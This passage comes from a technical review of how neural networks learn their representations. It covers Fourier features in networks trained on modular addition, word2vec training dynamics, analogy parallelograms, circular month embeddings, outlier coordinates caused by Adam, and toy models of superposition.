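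For p = 113, all 56 frequencies give the correct answer a score of 56 and every wrong answer a score of −0.5, a gap of about 1.01 per frequency. With equal weights, the transformer's five frequencies give the correct answer a score of 5 and the highest-scoring wrong answer, which is off by 16, a score of about 2.59, a gap of only 0.48 per frequency.

### An explicit solution and an optimal one

Gromov (2023), in *Grokking modular arithmetic*, wrote down weights that solve the task in a two-layer network whose hidden units square their input. A unit with frequency k computes

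(cos(2πka/p + φ₁) + cos(2πkb/p + φ₂))²,

and its outgoing weight to answer c is cos(2πkc/p + φ₃). Expanding the square produces, among other terms, a cosine of 2πk(a + b)/p + φ₁ + φ₂. If φ₁ + φ₂ = φ₃, the contributions of this term from all the units add up at the correct answer. The phases are otherwise random, so in a wide network the other terms mostly cancel. The solution uses every frequency, with several copies of each at different phases.

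Gromov found that ordinary gradient descent reached similar weights, with φ₁ + φ₂ − φ₃ concentrated around zero, even without weight decay. But an explicit solution doesn't explain why training reaches it rather than another solution. A network can also memorize the whole addition table without using waves, with two hidden units for each pair of inputs, or 25,538 units for p = 113.

Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023) describe this memorizing network in *Feature emergence via margin maximization* and prove that the waves have the larger margin. They consider the same kind of network as Gromov, with at least 4(p − 1) hidden units, and all p² pairs as training data. They measure the size of the weights by cubing the length of each unit's weight vector and adding up the cubes. This measure is cubic in the weights, like the network's output.

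The proof first finds the best single unit. A unit's contribution to the average gap between right and wrong scores is proportional to a sum over frequencies, in which each term multiplies the strengths of that frequency in the unit's three weight vectors (one for a, one for b and one for the output). If a unit splits its squared weights evenly between two frequencies, each strength falls by a factor of √2 and each product by a factor of 2.83, so the two products add up to only 0.71 of the single-frequency product. The best unit therefore uses a single frequency, and its phases satisfy Gromov's condition.

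The average gap is the same for every frequency, but the margin depends on the smallest gap. In the p = 7 example, using frequency 1 alone gives an average gap of 1.17 and a smallest gap of 0.38. The smallest gap can equal the average only if all wrong answers score the same, which requires using all the frequencies in equal amounts. Any network with the largest margin must therefore use every frequency.

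When the penalty on the weights is very small, the solution with the lowest penalized loss has nearly the largest margin, but the theorem does not show that gradient descent reaches that solution. In experiments with p = 71 and 500 hidden units, gradient descent came close. With squaring units and the matching penalty, almost every unit ended with a single frequency. With ReLU units and an ordinary penalty on squared weights, the strongest frequency typically accounted for about 90% of a unit's squared input weights. Both networks spread their units almost evenly over the 35 available frequencies.

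### Following the path of training

*Alternating Gradient Flows* (Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues, 2025) follows training from very small weights by tracking how well each dormant unit matches the remaining error. For a network of squaring units trained with squared error on all pairs, this match is a sum of triple products like the one in the margin proof, so each growing unit again aligns with a single frequency. Unlike the margin proof, this argument describes training itself and not just its best possible outcome.

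Kunin and colleagues allow encodings other than one-hot vectors. They represent the number *a* by a fixed list of *p* numbers, the template, shifted by *a* positions. Their analysis predicts that the network learns the template's frequencies from strongest to weakest. They tested this with *p* = 20 and a template made of three waves with strengths 10, 5 and 2.5. The predicted loss starts at 6.56 and falls to 1.56, 0.31 and zero as the network learns each wave, and gradient descent followed this sequence closely. The predicted minimum wait for a frequency to appear is proportional to one over the cube of its strength, so weaker frequencies take much longer. The derivation assumes, for simplicity, that all the units for a frequency become active together.

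All frequencies are equally strong in a one-hot vector, so this result gives no order. The complete table of sums gives none either, because if p is prime, doubling a, b and c (mod p) keeps every correct sum correct but permutes the frequencies. Since the data do not distinguish between the frequencies, the choice must come from the random initial weights or the random selection of training pairs. This is consistent with the four other runs by Nanda and colleagues, which had the same settings but different random seeds, and each of which produced a network that used a different set of frequencies.

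Later papers change some of the assumptions:

- *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) explains single-frequency units and aligned phases under cross-entropy, but still assumes squaring units, all pairs and a special initialization.
- *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) approximates the gradient for small weights and reports that its second-order terms are enough for a network to answer unseen pairs correctly. This gives some support to the use of squaring units.
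- *Sequential Group Composition* (2026) extends the method of Kunin and colleagues to sums of more than two terms, other finite groups and polynomial activations.

An analysis that assumes training on all the pairs can't explain grokking, because it leaves no unseen pairs to test. Nanda and colleagues found that the circuit formed gradually between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes through the data, before the loss on unseen pairs dropped. Weight decay then removed what remained of the memorized solution. *Provable Scaling Laws of Feature Emergence from Learning Dynamics of Grokking* (2025), by Tian, studies how features emerge during grokking.

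### Five frequencies or fifty-six?

The derivations correctly predict the form of the individual units, but the margin theorem gets the number of frequencies wrong for the transformer. Nanda and colleagues also counted the frequencies in other training runs:

| Transformer and training | Frequencies used | Frequencies available |
|---|---|---|
| One layer, p = 113, 30% of pairs | 3–5 | 56 |
| One layer, p = 113, 40–90% of pairs | 2–5 | 56 |
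| Two layers, p = 113 | 3–5 | 56 |
| p = 53 | 3–4 | 26 |
| p = 109 | 4–5 | 54 |
| p = 113, dropout instead of weight decay | 5–9 | 56 |

Dropout switches off random hidden units during training. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) also reports that a few frequencies often dominate in networks trained on modular addition.

The difference in the number of frequencies affects the rank of the output matrix. Each frequency needs a cosine and a sine direction, so a network with all 56 frequencies would have an output matrix of rank 112, almost the largest possible. The margin theorem therefore explains why the units specialize but not why the transformer's matrix has low rank. Morwani and colleagues present their result as an explanation of the features that Nanda and colleagues observed, but in their discussion they don't address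 the difference in number.

Transformers trained on up to 90% of the pairs still used at most five frequencies, so missing training pairs don't seem to explain why they used so few. The mainline transformer also had room for all 112 directions, because it represented each number with 128 activations.

The analysis by Kunin and colleagues doesn't explain why the trained network uses only five of the 56 frequencies either. It assumes squared error, which requires the network to output 1 for the correct answer and 0 for all others, and this target contains every frequency equally. After learning five frequencies, the network would still have 91% of its initial loss, so training would continue until it had learned the rest. Cross-entropy, which Nanda and colleagues used, only requires the correct answer to score much higher than the others, and a network with five frequencies can achieve this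 by increasing its weights.

Random competition inside each unit would not leave only five frequencies. If each of 512 units independently settled on one of the 56 frequencies at random, the chance that even one frequency would be missing would be below 1%. So the units must influence one another, or training must remove most of the frequencies later.

Weight decay plausibly explains why the transformer uses five frequencies rather than all 56. The theorem of Morwani and colleagues uses a penalty that grows as fast as the network's output. With ordinary weight decay on squaring units, the output grows with the cube of the weights but the penalty only with the square, so a few large units produce more output for the same penalty than many small ones. If every frequency gets the same number of equally large units and the sum of squared weights is fixed, the margin with K frequencies is proportional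 to the total gap divided by K^1.5. This ratio is 2.41/5^1.5 ≈ 0.22 for the transformer's five frequencies and 56.5/56^1.5 ≈ 0.13 for all 56, so the smaller set has the larger margin.

In a two-layer ReLU network, the output and the penalty both grow with the square of the weights, and Morwani and colleagues' ReLU networks did use all the frequencies. In the transformer, each number passes through six weight matrices to reach the scores, so the output should grow much faster than the penalty. The same effect makes weight decay favour low rank in deep linear networks. The dropout runs, which had no weight decay, used more frequencies, as this explanation predicts, but Nanda and colleagues suggest this is because dropout forces a network to keep redundant parts. The calculation also compares only possible end points of training, in a simpler network than the transformer. A better test would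 vary the depth and the penalty separately and count the frequencies.

### Knowing the symmetry in advance

All of these derivations write the weights as waves from the start. Theorists know to do this because the task has a symmetry. Adding 1 to both a and c keeps a correct sum correct, and this changes only the phase of a wave. The same approach works for other finite groups, where matrices called irreducible representations replace the frequencies. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) found such representations in trained networks, and Morwani and colleagues derive them from the margin for some groups. They report that for general finite groups, the solution with the largest margin may use only some of the representations, but for modular addition their theorem requires every frequency.

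The circuit would be much harder to recognize without this knowledge. If someone scrambled the labels of the 113 numbers, a network with one-hot inputs would learn the task exactly as before. Its weights would still be waves when arranged in the original order, but would look like noise to a researcher who didn't know that order.

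## Predicting learned representations from word statistics

In modular addition, the symmetry that produces waves is part of the task, and a theorist can write down the whole dataset, which nobody can do for English. But if training depends on the text only through statistics we can count, the derivation can use the measured counts instead of an invented distribution. Word embeddings, which represent each word of a vocabulary by a vector, come close to this case.

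### What word2vec learns

Let Pᵢ be the frequency of word i in a text, and let Pᵢⱼ be the probability that a random pair of nearby words consists of i and j. If words appeared independently of one another, Pᵢⱼ would equal PᵢPⱼ. Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025), in *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*, measure the departure from independence by the matrix

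M*ᵢⱼ = (Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ) / (½(Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ)).

An older measure, pointwise mutual information (PMI), is the logarithm of Pᵢⱼ/PᵢPⱼ. The two nearly agree for moderate ratios, but M* always stays between −2 and 2:

| Pᵢⱼ / PᵢPⱼ | M* | PMI |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2 | −∞ |
| 0.5 | −0.67 | −0.69 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 0.40 | 0.41 |
| 3 | 1 | 1.10 |
| 10 | 1.64 | 2.30 |

Mikolov and co-workers introduced the embedding program word2vec in 2013. It learns word vectors by gradient descent on real pairs of nearby words and on random pairs. If z is the dot product of the two words' vectors, the loss is log(1 + e^(−z)) for a real pair and log(1 + e^z) for a random one. Levy and Goldberg showed in 2014 that the best z for each pair is its pointwise mutual information (PMI). But the vectors have far fewer dimensions than the vocabulary has words, so their dot products can't match the whole PMI matrix. Levy and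 Goldberg's result doesn't show which part of the matrix word2vec learns.

Karkada and colleagues answer this for a simplified version of word2vec. They use one vector per word, where word2vec keeps two, and replace each loss by the first terms of its Taylor series around z = 0:

log(1 + e^(−z)) ≈ log 2 − z/2 + z²/8.

At z = 1 the approximation gives 0.318 and the exact loss is 0.313. At z = 3 the approximation still gives 0.318, but the exact loss has fallen to 0.049, so the argument is only safe for small dot products. Up to constants, each pair of words now contributes

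Pᵢⱼ(z²/4 − z) + PᵢPⱼ(z²/4 + z),

which is smallest at z = M*ᵢⱼ. The last simplification is to weight each pair by 1/(Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ), or in some other way that makes all pairs count equally. This reduces the influence of words like "the", as several of word2vec's practical tricks also do. The loss is then proportional to the sum over all pairs of (wᵢ·wⱼ − M*ᵢⱼ)², where wᵢ is the vector of word i.

Training is now a factorization of a known matrix, M*. Gradient flow from vanishingly small initial weights learns the eigenvectors of M* one after another, as in the two-layer linear network. A d-dimensional embedding ends up with the d eigenvectors that have the largest eigenvalues, each scaled by √λ, where λ is its eigenvalue, provided that these eigenvalues are positive. This does not require whitened inputs or aligned initial weights.

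The number of dimensions therefore fixes the final rank, and the text determines which directions the model learns and in what order. The loss depends only on dot products, which stay the same if all the vectors rotate together. So this theory predicts directions but gives no reason to expect any single coordinate to be sparse or meaningful.

Karkada and colleagues trained the simplified model on 2 billion words of English Wikipedia and compared it with ordinary word2vec. The singular values grew in a qualitatively similar way, and the learned features and scores on standard benchmarks were close. The strongest directions corresponded to recognizable topics. These results support the simplifications empirically but don't bound the error they introduce. With less convenient weights on the word pairs, finding the best factorization is computationally hard in general, and the paper's analysis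 can't determine which factorization gradient descent reaches.

### Why analogies form parallelograms

Word embeddings became famous for analogies, although the loss does not explicitly reward them. For example, the vector for "king" minus the vector for "man" plus the vector for "woman" lies close to the vector for "queen". An early explanation, *A Latent Variable Model Approach to PMI-based Word Embeddings* (2015), models a text as a random walk through a space of topics and derives that the dot product of two word vectors approximates the words' PMI. Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues object in *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (2025) that the perfect spherical symmetry this account assumes would make all the relevant eigenvalues of the PMI matrix equal, whereas the measured eigenvalues vary widely.

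Their own model describes each word by a list of yes-or-no attributes, such as royal or feminine, each of which independently changes the chance of co-occurrence. In the simplest version, an attribute of strength s multiplies Pᵢⱼ/PᵢPⱼ by 1 + s if the two words have the same value for it and by 1 − s if they differ. PMI is the logarithm of this ratio, so it is a sum with one term per attribute. Apart from a constant shared by all pairs, this sum is the dot product of the two words' vectors, which have one coordinate per attribute, equal to ±√γ, where γ = ½ log((1 + s)/(1 − s)).

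With strengths of 0.6 for royalty and 0.4 for gender, the vectors are:

| Word | Royal coordinate | Feminine coordinate |
|---|---|---|
| king | 0.83 | −0.65 |
| man | −0.83 | −0.65 |
| woman | −0.83 | 0.65 |
| queen | 0.83 | 0.65 |

King − man + woman is (0.83, 0.65), which is exactly the vector for queen. The PMI matrix also has low rank. Eight attributes can describe 256 words, but the 256 × 256 matrix has rank at most nine. Here the low rank follows from the structure of the data and requires no bias toward low rank in the training rule.

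If the embedding uses the ratio Pᵢⱼ/PᵢPⱼ without the logarithm, the product of 1 ± 0.6 and 1 ± 0.4 also contains a term for the two attributes together. This term adds a direction in which queen and man have the coordinate 1 and king and woman have −1, up to scale. King − man + woman then has the coordinate −3 instead of queen's 1, and the analogy fails. When all attributes are weak and have similar strengths, these combined directions have small eigenvalues, and an embedding with few dimensions leaves them out. But if the strengths are 0.8, 0.7 and 0.3, the combination of the first two has strength 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56 and enters the embedding before the third attribute.

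Korchinski and colleagues tested this on Wikipedia with a vocabulary of 10,000 words and a standard set of 19,544 analogies. Embeddings built from the logarithm did better than those built from the ratio, and their accuracy levelled off as the dimension grew, as in the model. The parallelograms were also robust in simulations. With 12 attributes, the model has 4,096 possible words. Keeping only 15% of them and adding noise to the counts still gave excellent accuracy once the embedding had 12 or more dimensions.

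The tests don't establish the model's premise that attributes act independently. The model also excludes words with several meanings, such as "bank", and attributes that make sense only within a category, such as "feline" among animals.

### Why months form a circle

Attributes with two values give parallelograms. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) study attributes that vary continuously, such as the time of year. Their main assumption is translation symmetry. For months, this means that the value of M* for a pair depends only on the interval between the two months, so January and March would have the same value as June and August.

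Four seasons are enough to show what follows. Suppose M* is 1 for a season with itself, 0.5 for neighbouring seasons and 0.2 for opposite ones. Listing the seasons from spring to winter gives

| | Spring | Summer | Autumn | Winter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spring | 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Summer | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Autumn | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Winter | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 |

Each row is the previous one shifted by one place. The eigenvectors are (1, 1, 1, 1) with eigenvalue 2.2, (1, 0, −1, 0) and (0, 1, 0, −1) with eigenvalue 0.8, and (1, −1, 1, −1) with eigenvalue 0.2. The first has the same value for every season, so it disappears when we subtract the average vector. The next two are a cosine and a sine that complete one cycle per year. Plotting them against each other puts spring, summer, autumn and winter at the corners of a square, in order.

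The same argument works for any number of equally spaced words. Shifting a wave changes only its phase, so a matrix that is unchanged by a shift has sines and cosines as its eigenvectors. This is also why waves solve modular addition, although the symmetry is exact in that task and has to be measured in word statistics. Twelve months have a pair of waves for each whole number of cycles per year from one to five, plus one wave that alternates in sign from month to month.

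The eigenvalues depend on how fast co-occurrence falls off with distance. On Wikipedia, an exponential decay e^(−Δ/σ) fits the months well, where Δ is the interval in units of six months and the full formula adds the contributions from earlier and later years. For a large number of words spread evenly around the year, the amplitude of the wave with n cycles is, up to a common factor,

aₙ = √(2σ / (1 + σ²π²n²)).

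The variance along each direction is proportional to the square of its amplitude. At σ = 1, the squares are 0.184 for one cycle and 0.049 for two, so the first circle has about 3.7 times the variance of the second. (For exactly twelve months the ratio is about 3.5.) A two-dimensional plot therefore shows a circle, and a third dimension bends it into a saddle, because the next wave goes up and down twice a year. A smaller σ brings the amplitudes closer together, and at σ = 0.1 the ratio is only 1.3.

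### Years and maps

Years don't wrap around, so the waves have to fit a line with two ends and no longer complete whole numbers of cycles. Karkada and colleagues solve this case too, for the same exponential decay. If the years run from x = −1 to x = 1 and σ = 1, the first two waves are sin(2.03x) and cos(3.29x) minus a constant. The first rises through most of the range and the second is highest in the middle, so plotting one against the other gives an arch. Faster waves with smaller amplitudes add the ripples that other researchers had seen in language models.

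These waves also explain why a weighted sum of a word's coordinates can recover its date. Adding up sines can approximate a straight line. For a long series that wraps around, the slowest sine alone leaves 39% of the squared error, and the five slowest together leave 11%. Karkada and colleagues prove that the error falls in inverse proportion to the number of dimensions used. They found the same scaling for the years 1900 to 2020, a case slightly outside the theorem because those years don't wrap around.

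For places, the assumption is that co-occurrence depends on geographical distance. The 48 contiguous US states don't lie on a regular grid, so the eigenvectors have no simple formula and are computed numerically. They vary slowly across the map, roughly from coast to coast and from north to south.

### What Karkada and colleagues fitted and what they predicted

The co-occurrence counts come from 3.37 million Wikipedia articles, with a vocabulary of 25,000 words. The embeddings were calculated directly from the eigenvectors of M*, without running word2vec. The Wikipedia comparison therefore tests whether the symmetry holds closely enough to determine the geometry. The claim that gradient descent produces such embeddings rests on the earlier work on word2vec.

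| Words | Fitted or chosen | Predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Months | The decay length σ | Sines and cosines, their whole-number frequencies and relative amplitudes |
| Years | σ and a constant shift | The wave shapes, their frequencies and relative amplitudes |
| US states | Height and width of the decay, chosen by eye | The patterns across the map |

One fitted number thus accounts for the shape of the whole curve, so it is hard to attribute the agreement to the fit. The curve for the years does, however, have visible kinks at the two world wars, about which Wikipedia has unusually many articles. "May" also falls off the circle, because it is a verb as well as a month, and Karkada and colleagues left it out when they computed the axes.

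The theory usually gets the overall size of the curve wrong. The proofs assume that M* has no negative eigenvalues (is positive semi-definite), but on Wikipedia it has about as many negative as positive ones. A model with a single vector per word can't represent the negative modes. A model with two vectors per word, as in word2vec, represents them as if they were positive, given a suitable initialization. A revised version of the theory allows for this, but its σ would have to come from an analysis of the whole vocabulary. Karkada and colleagues instead kept the simpler fit to the words of interest.

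The diagonal of the matrix, where each month is paired with itself, doesn't follow the fitted decay either. They point out that the deviation adds the same amount to every eigenvalue, so it can't change their order. But it can change their ratios, so the predicted relative amplitudes are less certain than the predicted frequencies.

### Removing the evidence that months are related

Karkada and colleagues ran a stricter test by deleting the statistics that supposedly produce the circle. They set Pᵢⱼ = PᵢPⱼ for every pair of months, as if the months occurred independently of one another. They describe this as removing all sentences in which two months occur together, but they edited only the matrix. If the embedding had as many dimensions as there are words and M* had no negative eigenvalues, the months' vectors would then all be perpendicular and form no circle. But in an embedding with 1,000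 dimensions, the months still formed a circle in the right order, and their dot products closely matched the original month-to-month statistics.

This is because many other words are seasonal. "Ski" occurs more often near "December" than near "August", while "beach" occurs more often near "August". Karkada and colleagues propose a latent-variable model in which an unobserved variable, the time of year, affects the frequency of all such words. Each word is most common at a particular time of year and becomes rarer away from it.

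Suppose that the frequency of every seasonal word follows a cosine over the year, from 50% above average at its peak to 50% below average six months later. Averaged over the year, two words with the same peak co-occur 12.5% more often than chance, and two words with opposite peaks 12.5% less often. Any pair's co-occurrence depends only on the interval between their peaks, so the symmetry that the earlier argument assumed follows from this model. With 1,000 such words, the two eigenvalues of the yearly wave are about 62. Setting the 144 entries for pairs of months to zero shifts each eigenvalue by less than 2. The leading eigenvectors hardly change and still place the months on a circle.

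An embedding with fewer dimensions discards the weak modes that would record the edit. Korchinski and colleagues give the same explanation for analogies. Earlier researchers had found that king − man + woman still gives queen after they removed every sentence containing a pair such as "king" and "queen". In the attribute model, this removal changes only one entry in each row of the PMI matrix, while the important eigenvalues grow in proportion to the number of words. On Wikipedia, deleting the corresponding entries lowered accuracy only slightly.

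To check that seasonal words carry the information, Karkada and colleagues built a small matrix from the 12 months and ten seasonal words, again with no month-to-month statistics. The months came out in the right order. They did not when the seasonal words were replaced with the number words from "one" to "seventeen". The test is not fully independent, because the measure of how seasonal a word is was based on its similarity to the months and on their calendar order. But the failure of the number words still shows that the seasonal words can't be replaced with just any others.

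### A feature-learning algorithm on web text

Pair counts also determine everything that a linear recursive feature machine learns from text as it alternates between fitting a predictor and rescaling the inputs. Cheng, Kiani and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Dynamics and Finite-Sample Trajectory Recovery of Linear Recursive Feature Machines*, solve this algorithm for uncorrelated inputs of equal variance and targets that a low-rank matrix generates, plus noise. Each direction then evolves on its own. If s is the true strength of a direction and f the predictor's current strength, the next value is

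s√(f² + ε) / (√(f² + ε) + λ),

where λ is the penalty on large weights and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. With λ = 0.3 and ε = 0.0001, a direction of strength 1 goes from 0.77 to 0.72 and ends near 0.70. A direction of strength 0.25 goes from 0.19 to 0.10 and ends near 0.01. These are almost the values (0.7 and 0) that weight decay gives in a two-layer linear network, because in both cases the end point minimizes the squared error plus a multiple of the nuclear norm (slightly smoothed here). For this algorithm, the end point is known for any dataset, but the simple path requires the uncorrelated inputs.

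Cheng and colleagues also prove that with n examples and d input dimensions, the path stays within a distance of order √(d/n) of the path for unlimited data. The error doesn't build up, even though every update reuses the same examples.

They then ran the algorithm on OpenWebText, a collection of English web pages, to predict a word from the unordered set of words around it. There were about a billion examples and 20,000 words. One pass over the text took two hours and reduced it to two matrices, one with the correlations between the inputs and one with those between inputs and targets. Ten updates then took a minute and a half. The first update concentrated the weight in a much smaller number of directions, and later ones kept changing which words were close together:

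| Word | Nearest words after one update | After five updates |
|---|---|---|
| crushed | lightly, toss, dip | chopped, lemon, powder |
| improves | drastically, negatively, vastly | improving, improved, enhance |
| brent | shawn, casey, dale | crude, rig, oil |
| arch | carved, lodge, hollow | kernel, gnome, ubuntu |

Most of these changes look like improvements, though the neighbours of "arch" only switched from words about buildings to words about the Linux operating system. The published list contains the words whose neighbours changed most, so it doesn't show what happened to a typical word. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that the text violates the assumptions of their theory, since words are correlated and differ greatly in frequency. When the inputs are correlated, the important directions can rotate between updates, and the one-number equation no longer applies. The run also doesn't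 train a neural network by gradient descent. It shows that linear fits to pair counts can organize words by meaning, but it doesn't show that a network takes the same path.

### From word pairs to language models

Pair counts discard word order. "The dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" contribute nearly the same counts, so a program that used only M* could not determine which sentence is more likely. Language models instead learn to predict the next word (or part of a word) from everything before it.

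*On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction* (Zhao and Thrampoulidis, 2025) replaces the matrix of word pairs with one that has a row for each word and a column for each context. An entry is 1 if the word ever follows that context in the training text and 0 if it never does. The paper then subtracts each column's average from its entries. For example, if 3 of 12 words can follow a context, their entries become 0.75 and the others become −0.25. The singular vectors of the resulting matrix describe the main directions of the learned word and context vectors in the limit of very weak weight decay. The proof covers symmetric cases, and experiments support the approximation in others.

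In a small artificial dataset with sentences such as "The organism that grows roots is…", the first direction separated plants from animals. The second separated mammals from other animals, but among plants it contrasted growing roots with reproducing by pollen, so even in this dataset a direction did not always match one human concept. Zhao and Thrampoulidis found that combinations of signs across directions were easier to interpret. One sign picked out animals, two mammals and three cats. They also used the solution of Saxe and colleagues to derive that directions with larger singular values develop first, but this result holds only for squared error, and language models normally train with cross-entropy.

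Like most proofs of neural collapse, this analysis uses the unconstrained features model, so it leaves out the layers that compute each context's vector from the words. It also requires at least as many dimensions as words. The language model Gemma 2 2B doesn't meet this requirement, since it has 2,304 dimensions and a vocabulary of 256,000. The symmetry theorems for months and years similarly require the dimension to be at least the rank of M*, although the argument about seasonal words relaxes this.

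Karkada and colleagues nevertheless found the predicted shapes in Gemma 2 2B. They gave it prompts such as "The month of the year is January" and recorded its activations at the last word. The months formed a circle, the years formed an arch, and the activations for the states varied slowly across the map. The states showed the same pattern in EmbeddingGemma, a smaller model that turns sentences into vectors. The predictions used Wikipedia's statistics and had no parameters fitted to Gemma's activations. However, Karkada and colleagues mostly compared plots, and other structure was sometimes stronger. Years with the same last digits had similar vectors because Gemma reads digits separately, and the strongest direction for the states, which Karkada and colleagues left out, reflected whether a state's name had two parts.

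Karkada and colleagues suggest, based on earlier studies, that this agreement may arise because language models learn pairwise correlations early and build on them. They don't derive this from a transformer's training. Pair counts also can't explain how context changed Gemma's representation of "May" in one of their experiments. Given only the word, Gemma placed it off the circle in every layer, much as the word embeddings did. When the prompt made clear that "May" was a month, its representation moved towards its place between April and June over successive layers.

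## Sparse activations and neurons shared between features

Like word vectors, the hidden layers of a linear network have no preferred coordinates. The rank of a matrix doesn't depend on the choice of coordinates, so theorists can derive it without mentioning individual neurons. But they can show that most neurons are inactive, or that a neuron responds to only one feature, only if something in the architecture or the training rule distinguishes neurons from other directions.

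### Rotating a hidden layer

A two-layer linear network computes W₂W₁x. If O is a rotation, replacing W₁ with OW₁ and W₂ with W₂Oᵀ rotates the hidden activations but leaves the output unchanged, because OᵀO is the identity matrix. The gradients rotate in the same way, so gradient descent from the rotated weights follows a rotated copy of the original path and ends at a rotated copy of the original trained network. If the initial weights are independent draws from a bell curve centered at zero, all rotations of the starting point are equally likely, and so are all rotations of the trained network.

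These networks all have the same singular values, so a prediction about rank holds for all of them, but their neurons can look very different. For example, a rotation by 45° turns the activations (1, 0) and (0, 1) of two features into (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71), so each neuron responds to both features, like the units that held a + b and a − b in the introduction. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li et al., 2026) uses this example to show that polysemantic neurons don't imply a shortage of dimensions. The two features' directions are still at right angles, and the next layer can undo the rotation without losing information.

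Weight decay preserves the symmetry, because a rotation doesn't change the sum of the squared weights. A penalty on the absolute values of the activations breaks it, since the penalty is 1 for (1, 0) but 1.41 for the same vector rotated by 45°, (0.71, 0.71). An elementwise nonlinearity such as ReLU also breaks it. ReLU turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). But if we first rotate (1, −1) by 45°, we get (1.41, 0), which ReLU doesn't change, and rotating back gives (1, −1).

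The optimizer can break the symmetry too. Adam, a common optimizer for language models, divides each weight's step by a running estimate of the size of that weight's gradient. In the two-weight network from the introduction, the gradient always lies along (1, 2), and gradient descent ends at (0.2, 0.4). Adam's division cancels the factor of 2, so both weights move equally and end at (1/3, 1/3). If we first rotate the coordinates so that one axis points along (1, 2), Adam ends at (0.2, 0.4) instead.

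A privileged basis is a set of coordinates that training treats differently from rotated ones. The diagonal networks that learned sparse weights from a small initialization had one because of their wiring. A privileged basis allows features to line up with neurons, but it doesn't guarantee that they will.

### Outlier coordinates in transformers

The layers of a transformer pass information through the residual stream, a list of numbers that each layer reads and adds to. In practice, a few of these numbers take extremely large values. This is surprising because each layer reads and writes through weight matrices that could absorb any rotation of the stream, so no coordinate should have a special role.

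In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) looked for the cause in a model with 200 million weights. They measured kurtosis, the average fourth power of an activation vector's coordinates divided by the square of their average squared value. If features had random directions, the coordinates would look like draws from a bell curve, with a kurtosis of 3. One coordinate 20 times as large as the rest would raise the kurtosis of the model's 1,280 coordinates to about 74. The actual kurtosis was far above 3, but it fell to almost exactly 3 after a random rotation of the activations.

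The researchers first suspected that layer normalization caused the outliers, because it rescales the activations and treats the coordinates slightly differently from one another. But the outliers remained after they replaced it with a version that treats all rotations alike. Rounding errors also seemed an unlikely cause, since rotating the trained model's weights hardly changed its loss.

Elhage, Lasenby and Olah then trained models with fixed random rotations between the residual stream and the layers. When every connection used the same rotation, the stream had ordinary coordinates and the outliers appeared in the coordinates the layers computed in. When each connection used a different rotation, the outliers almost disappeared. Both models performed as well as the original, so the privileged basis seems to be a side effect of training that isn't needed for good performance. They suspected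 by elimination that Adam was the cause, but did not claim to have proved it.

Caples and Neuhaus tested this suspicion in a forum post, *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*. They trained the same 12-million-weight model on children's stories with two optimizers. With Adam, the kurtosis rose to more than 100 above the bell-curve value. With SGD plus momentum, which treats all rotations alike, the kurtosis stayed near that value throughout training. SGD needed about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss.

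This is good evidence that Adam causes the outliers in that model, but Caples and Neuhaus don't know exactly how. A coordinate with large values also need not represent a single feature, so the experiments don't show what the outlier coordinates will represent.

### More features than dimensions

Even with a privileged basis, a layer can't give every feature its own neuron if it has more features than neurons. In superposition, a network represents more features than it has dimensions, at the cost of some interference between them. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, studied when this happens in a small network:

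x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b).

The input x is a list of n features. Each one is zero with probability S and otherwise drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The matrix W compresses the features into m numbers, where m is smaller than n, and its transpose expands them back to n numbers. Column i of W is the direction of feature i. Training minimizes the squared error between x and the reconstruction x′, with each feature weighted by a chosen importance.

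In one experiment, the network had 20 features and 5 dimensions, and each feature was 0.7 times as important as the one before. When every feature was always active, the network stored only the five most important, in directions at right angles to each other. A version without the ReLU did this at every level of sparsity. With the ReLU, the network stored more features as they became rarer, in overlapping directions. The less important features began to overlap first. A larger network with 80 features and 20 dimensions behaved similarly.

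The ReLU matters because it can reduce the error on inputs with one active feature, which account for most of the error when features are rare. If feature 1 has the value t and the others are zero, the network's output for another feature j, before the bias and the ReLU, is t times the dot product of the directions for features 1 and j. In a linear network, any nonzero dot product causes an error. The ReLU removes the error if the dot product is negative. A negative bias can also remove small positive errors, although it shrinks the correct outputs too.

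Features therefore tend to point away from one another. Three features in a plane can point 120° apart, so that the dot product of each pair is −½ and the network recovers any one of them perfectly. But as Shi and colleagues point out, the three directions sum to zero. If all three features are equally active, the hidden activations are the same as for an empty input, so no readout could distinguish the two inputs.

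Elhage and colleagues also trained networks to represent 400 equally important features in 30 dimensions. They defined the share of a dimension that a feature receives as |wᵢ|² / Σⱼ(ŵᵢ·wⱼ)², where wᵢ is the feature's vector and ŵᵢ is that vector scaled to length 1. This share is 1 for a feature at right angles to all the others, ½ for each feature in an opposite pair and ⅔ for each feature in a triangle. The measured shares clustered at these and a few other fractions, including ¾ for tetrahedra and ⅖ for pentagons. Elhage and colleagues think this neat geometry is probably at least partly specific to the toy model.

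Rotating W leaves WᵀW unchanged, so all these findings concern directions rather than individual neurons. To study neurons, Elhage and colleagues added a ReLU to the hidden layer. Features then lined up with neurons, and many neurons represented a single feature. As features became rarer, more neurons represented several features. In this experiment, the researchers trained 1,000 small networks at each level of sparsity and kept the one with the lowest loss, so the results are better evidence about the optimum than about a typical training run. The hidden ReLU also wasn't useful for this task. When the hidden layer had a bias, training made the bias positive, which avoided the nonlinearity.

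### Two features in one dimension

In the smallest case, which is easy to work out by hand, two independent, equally important features share one hidden dimension. Each is active with probability p and, when active, takes a value drawn uniformly between 0 and 1.

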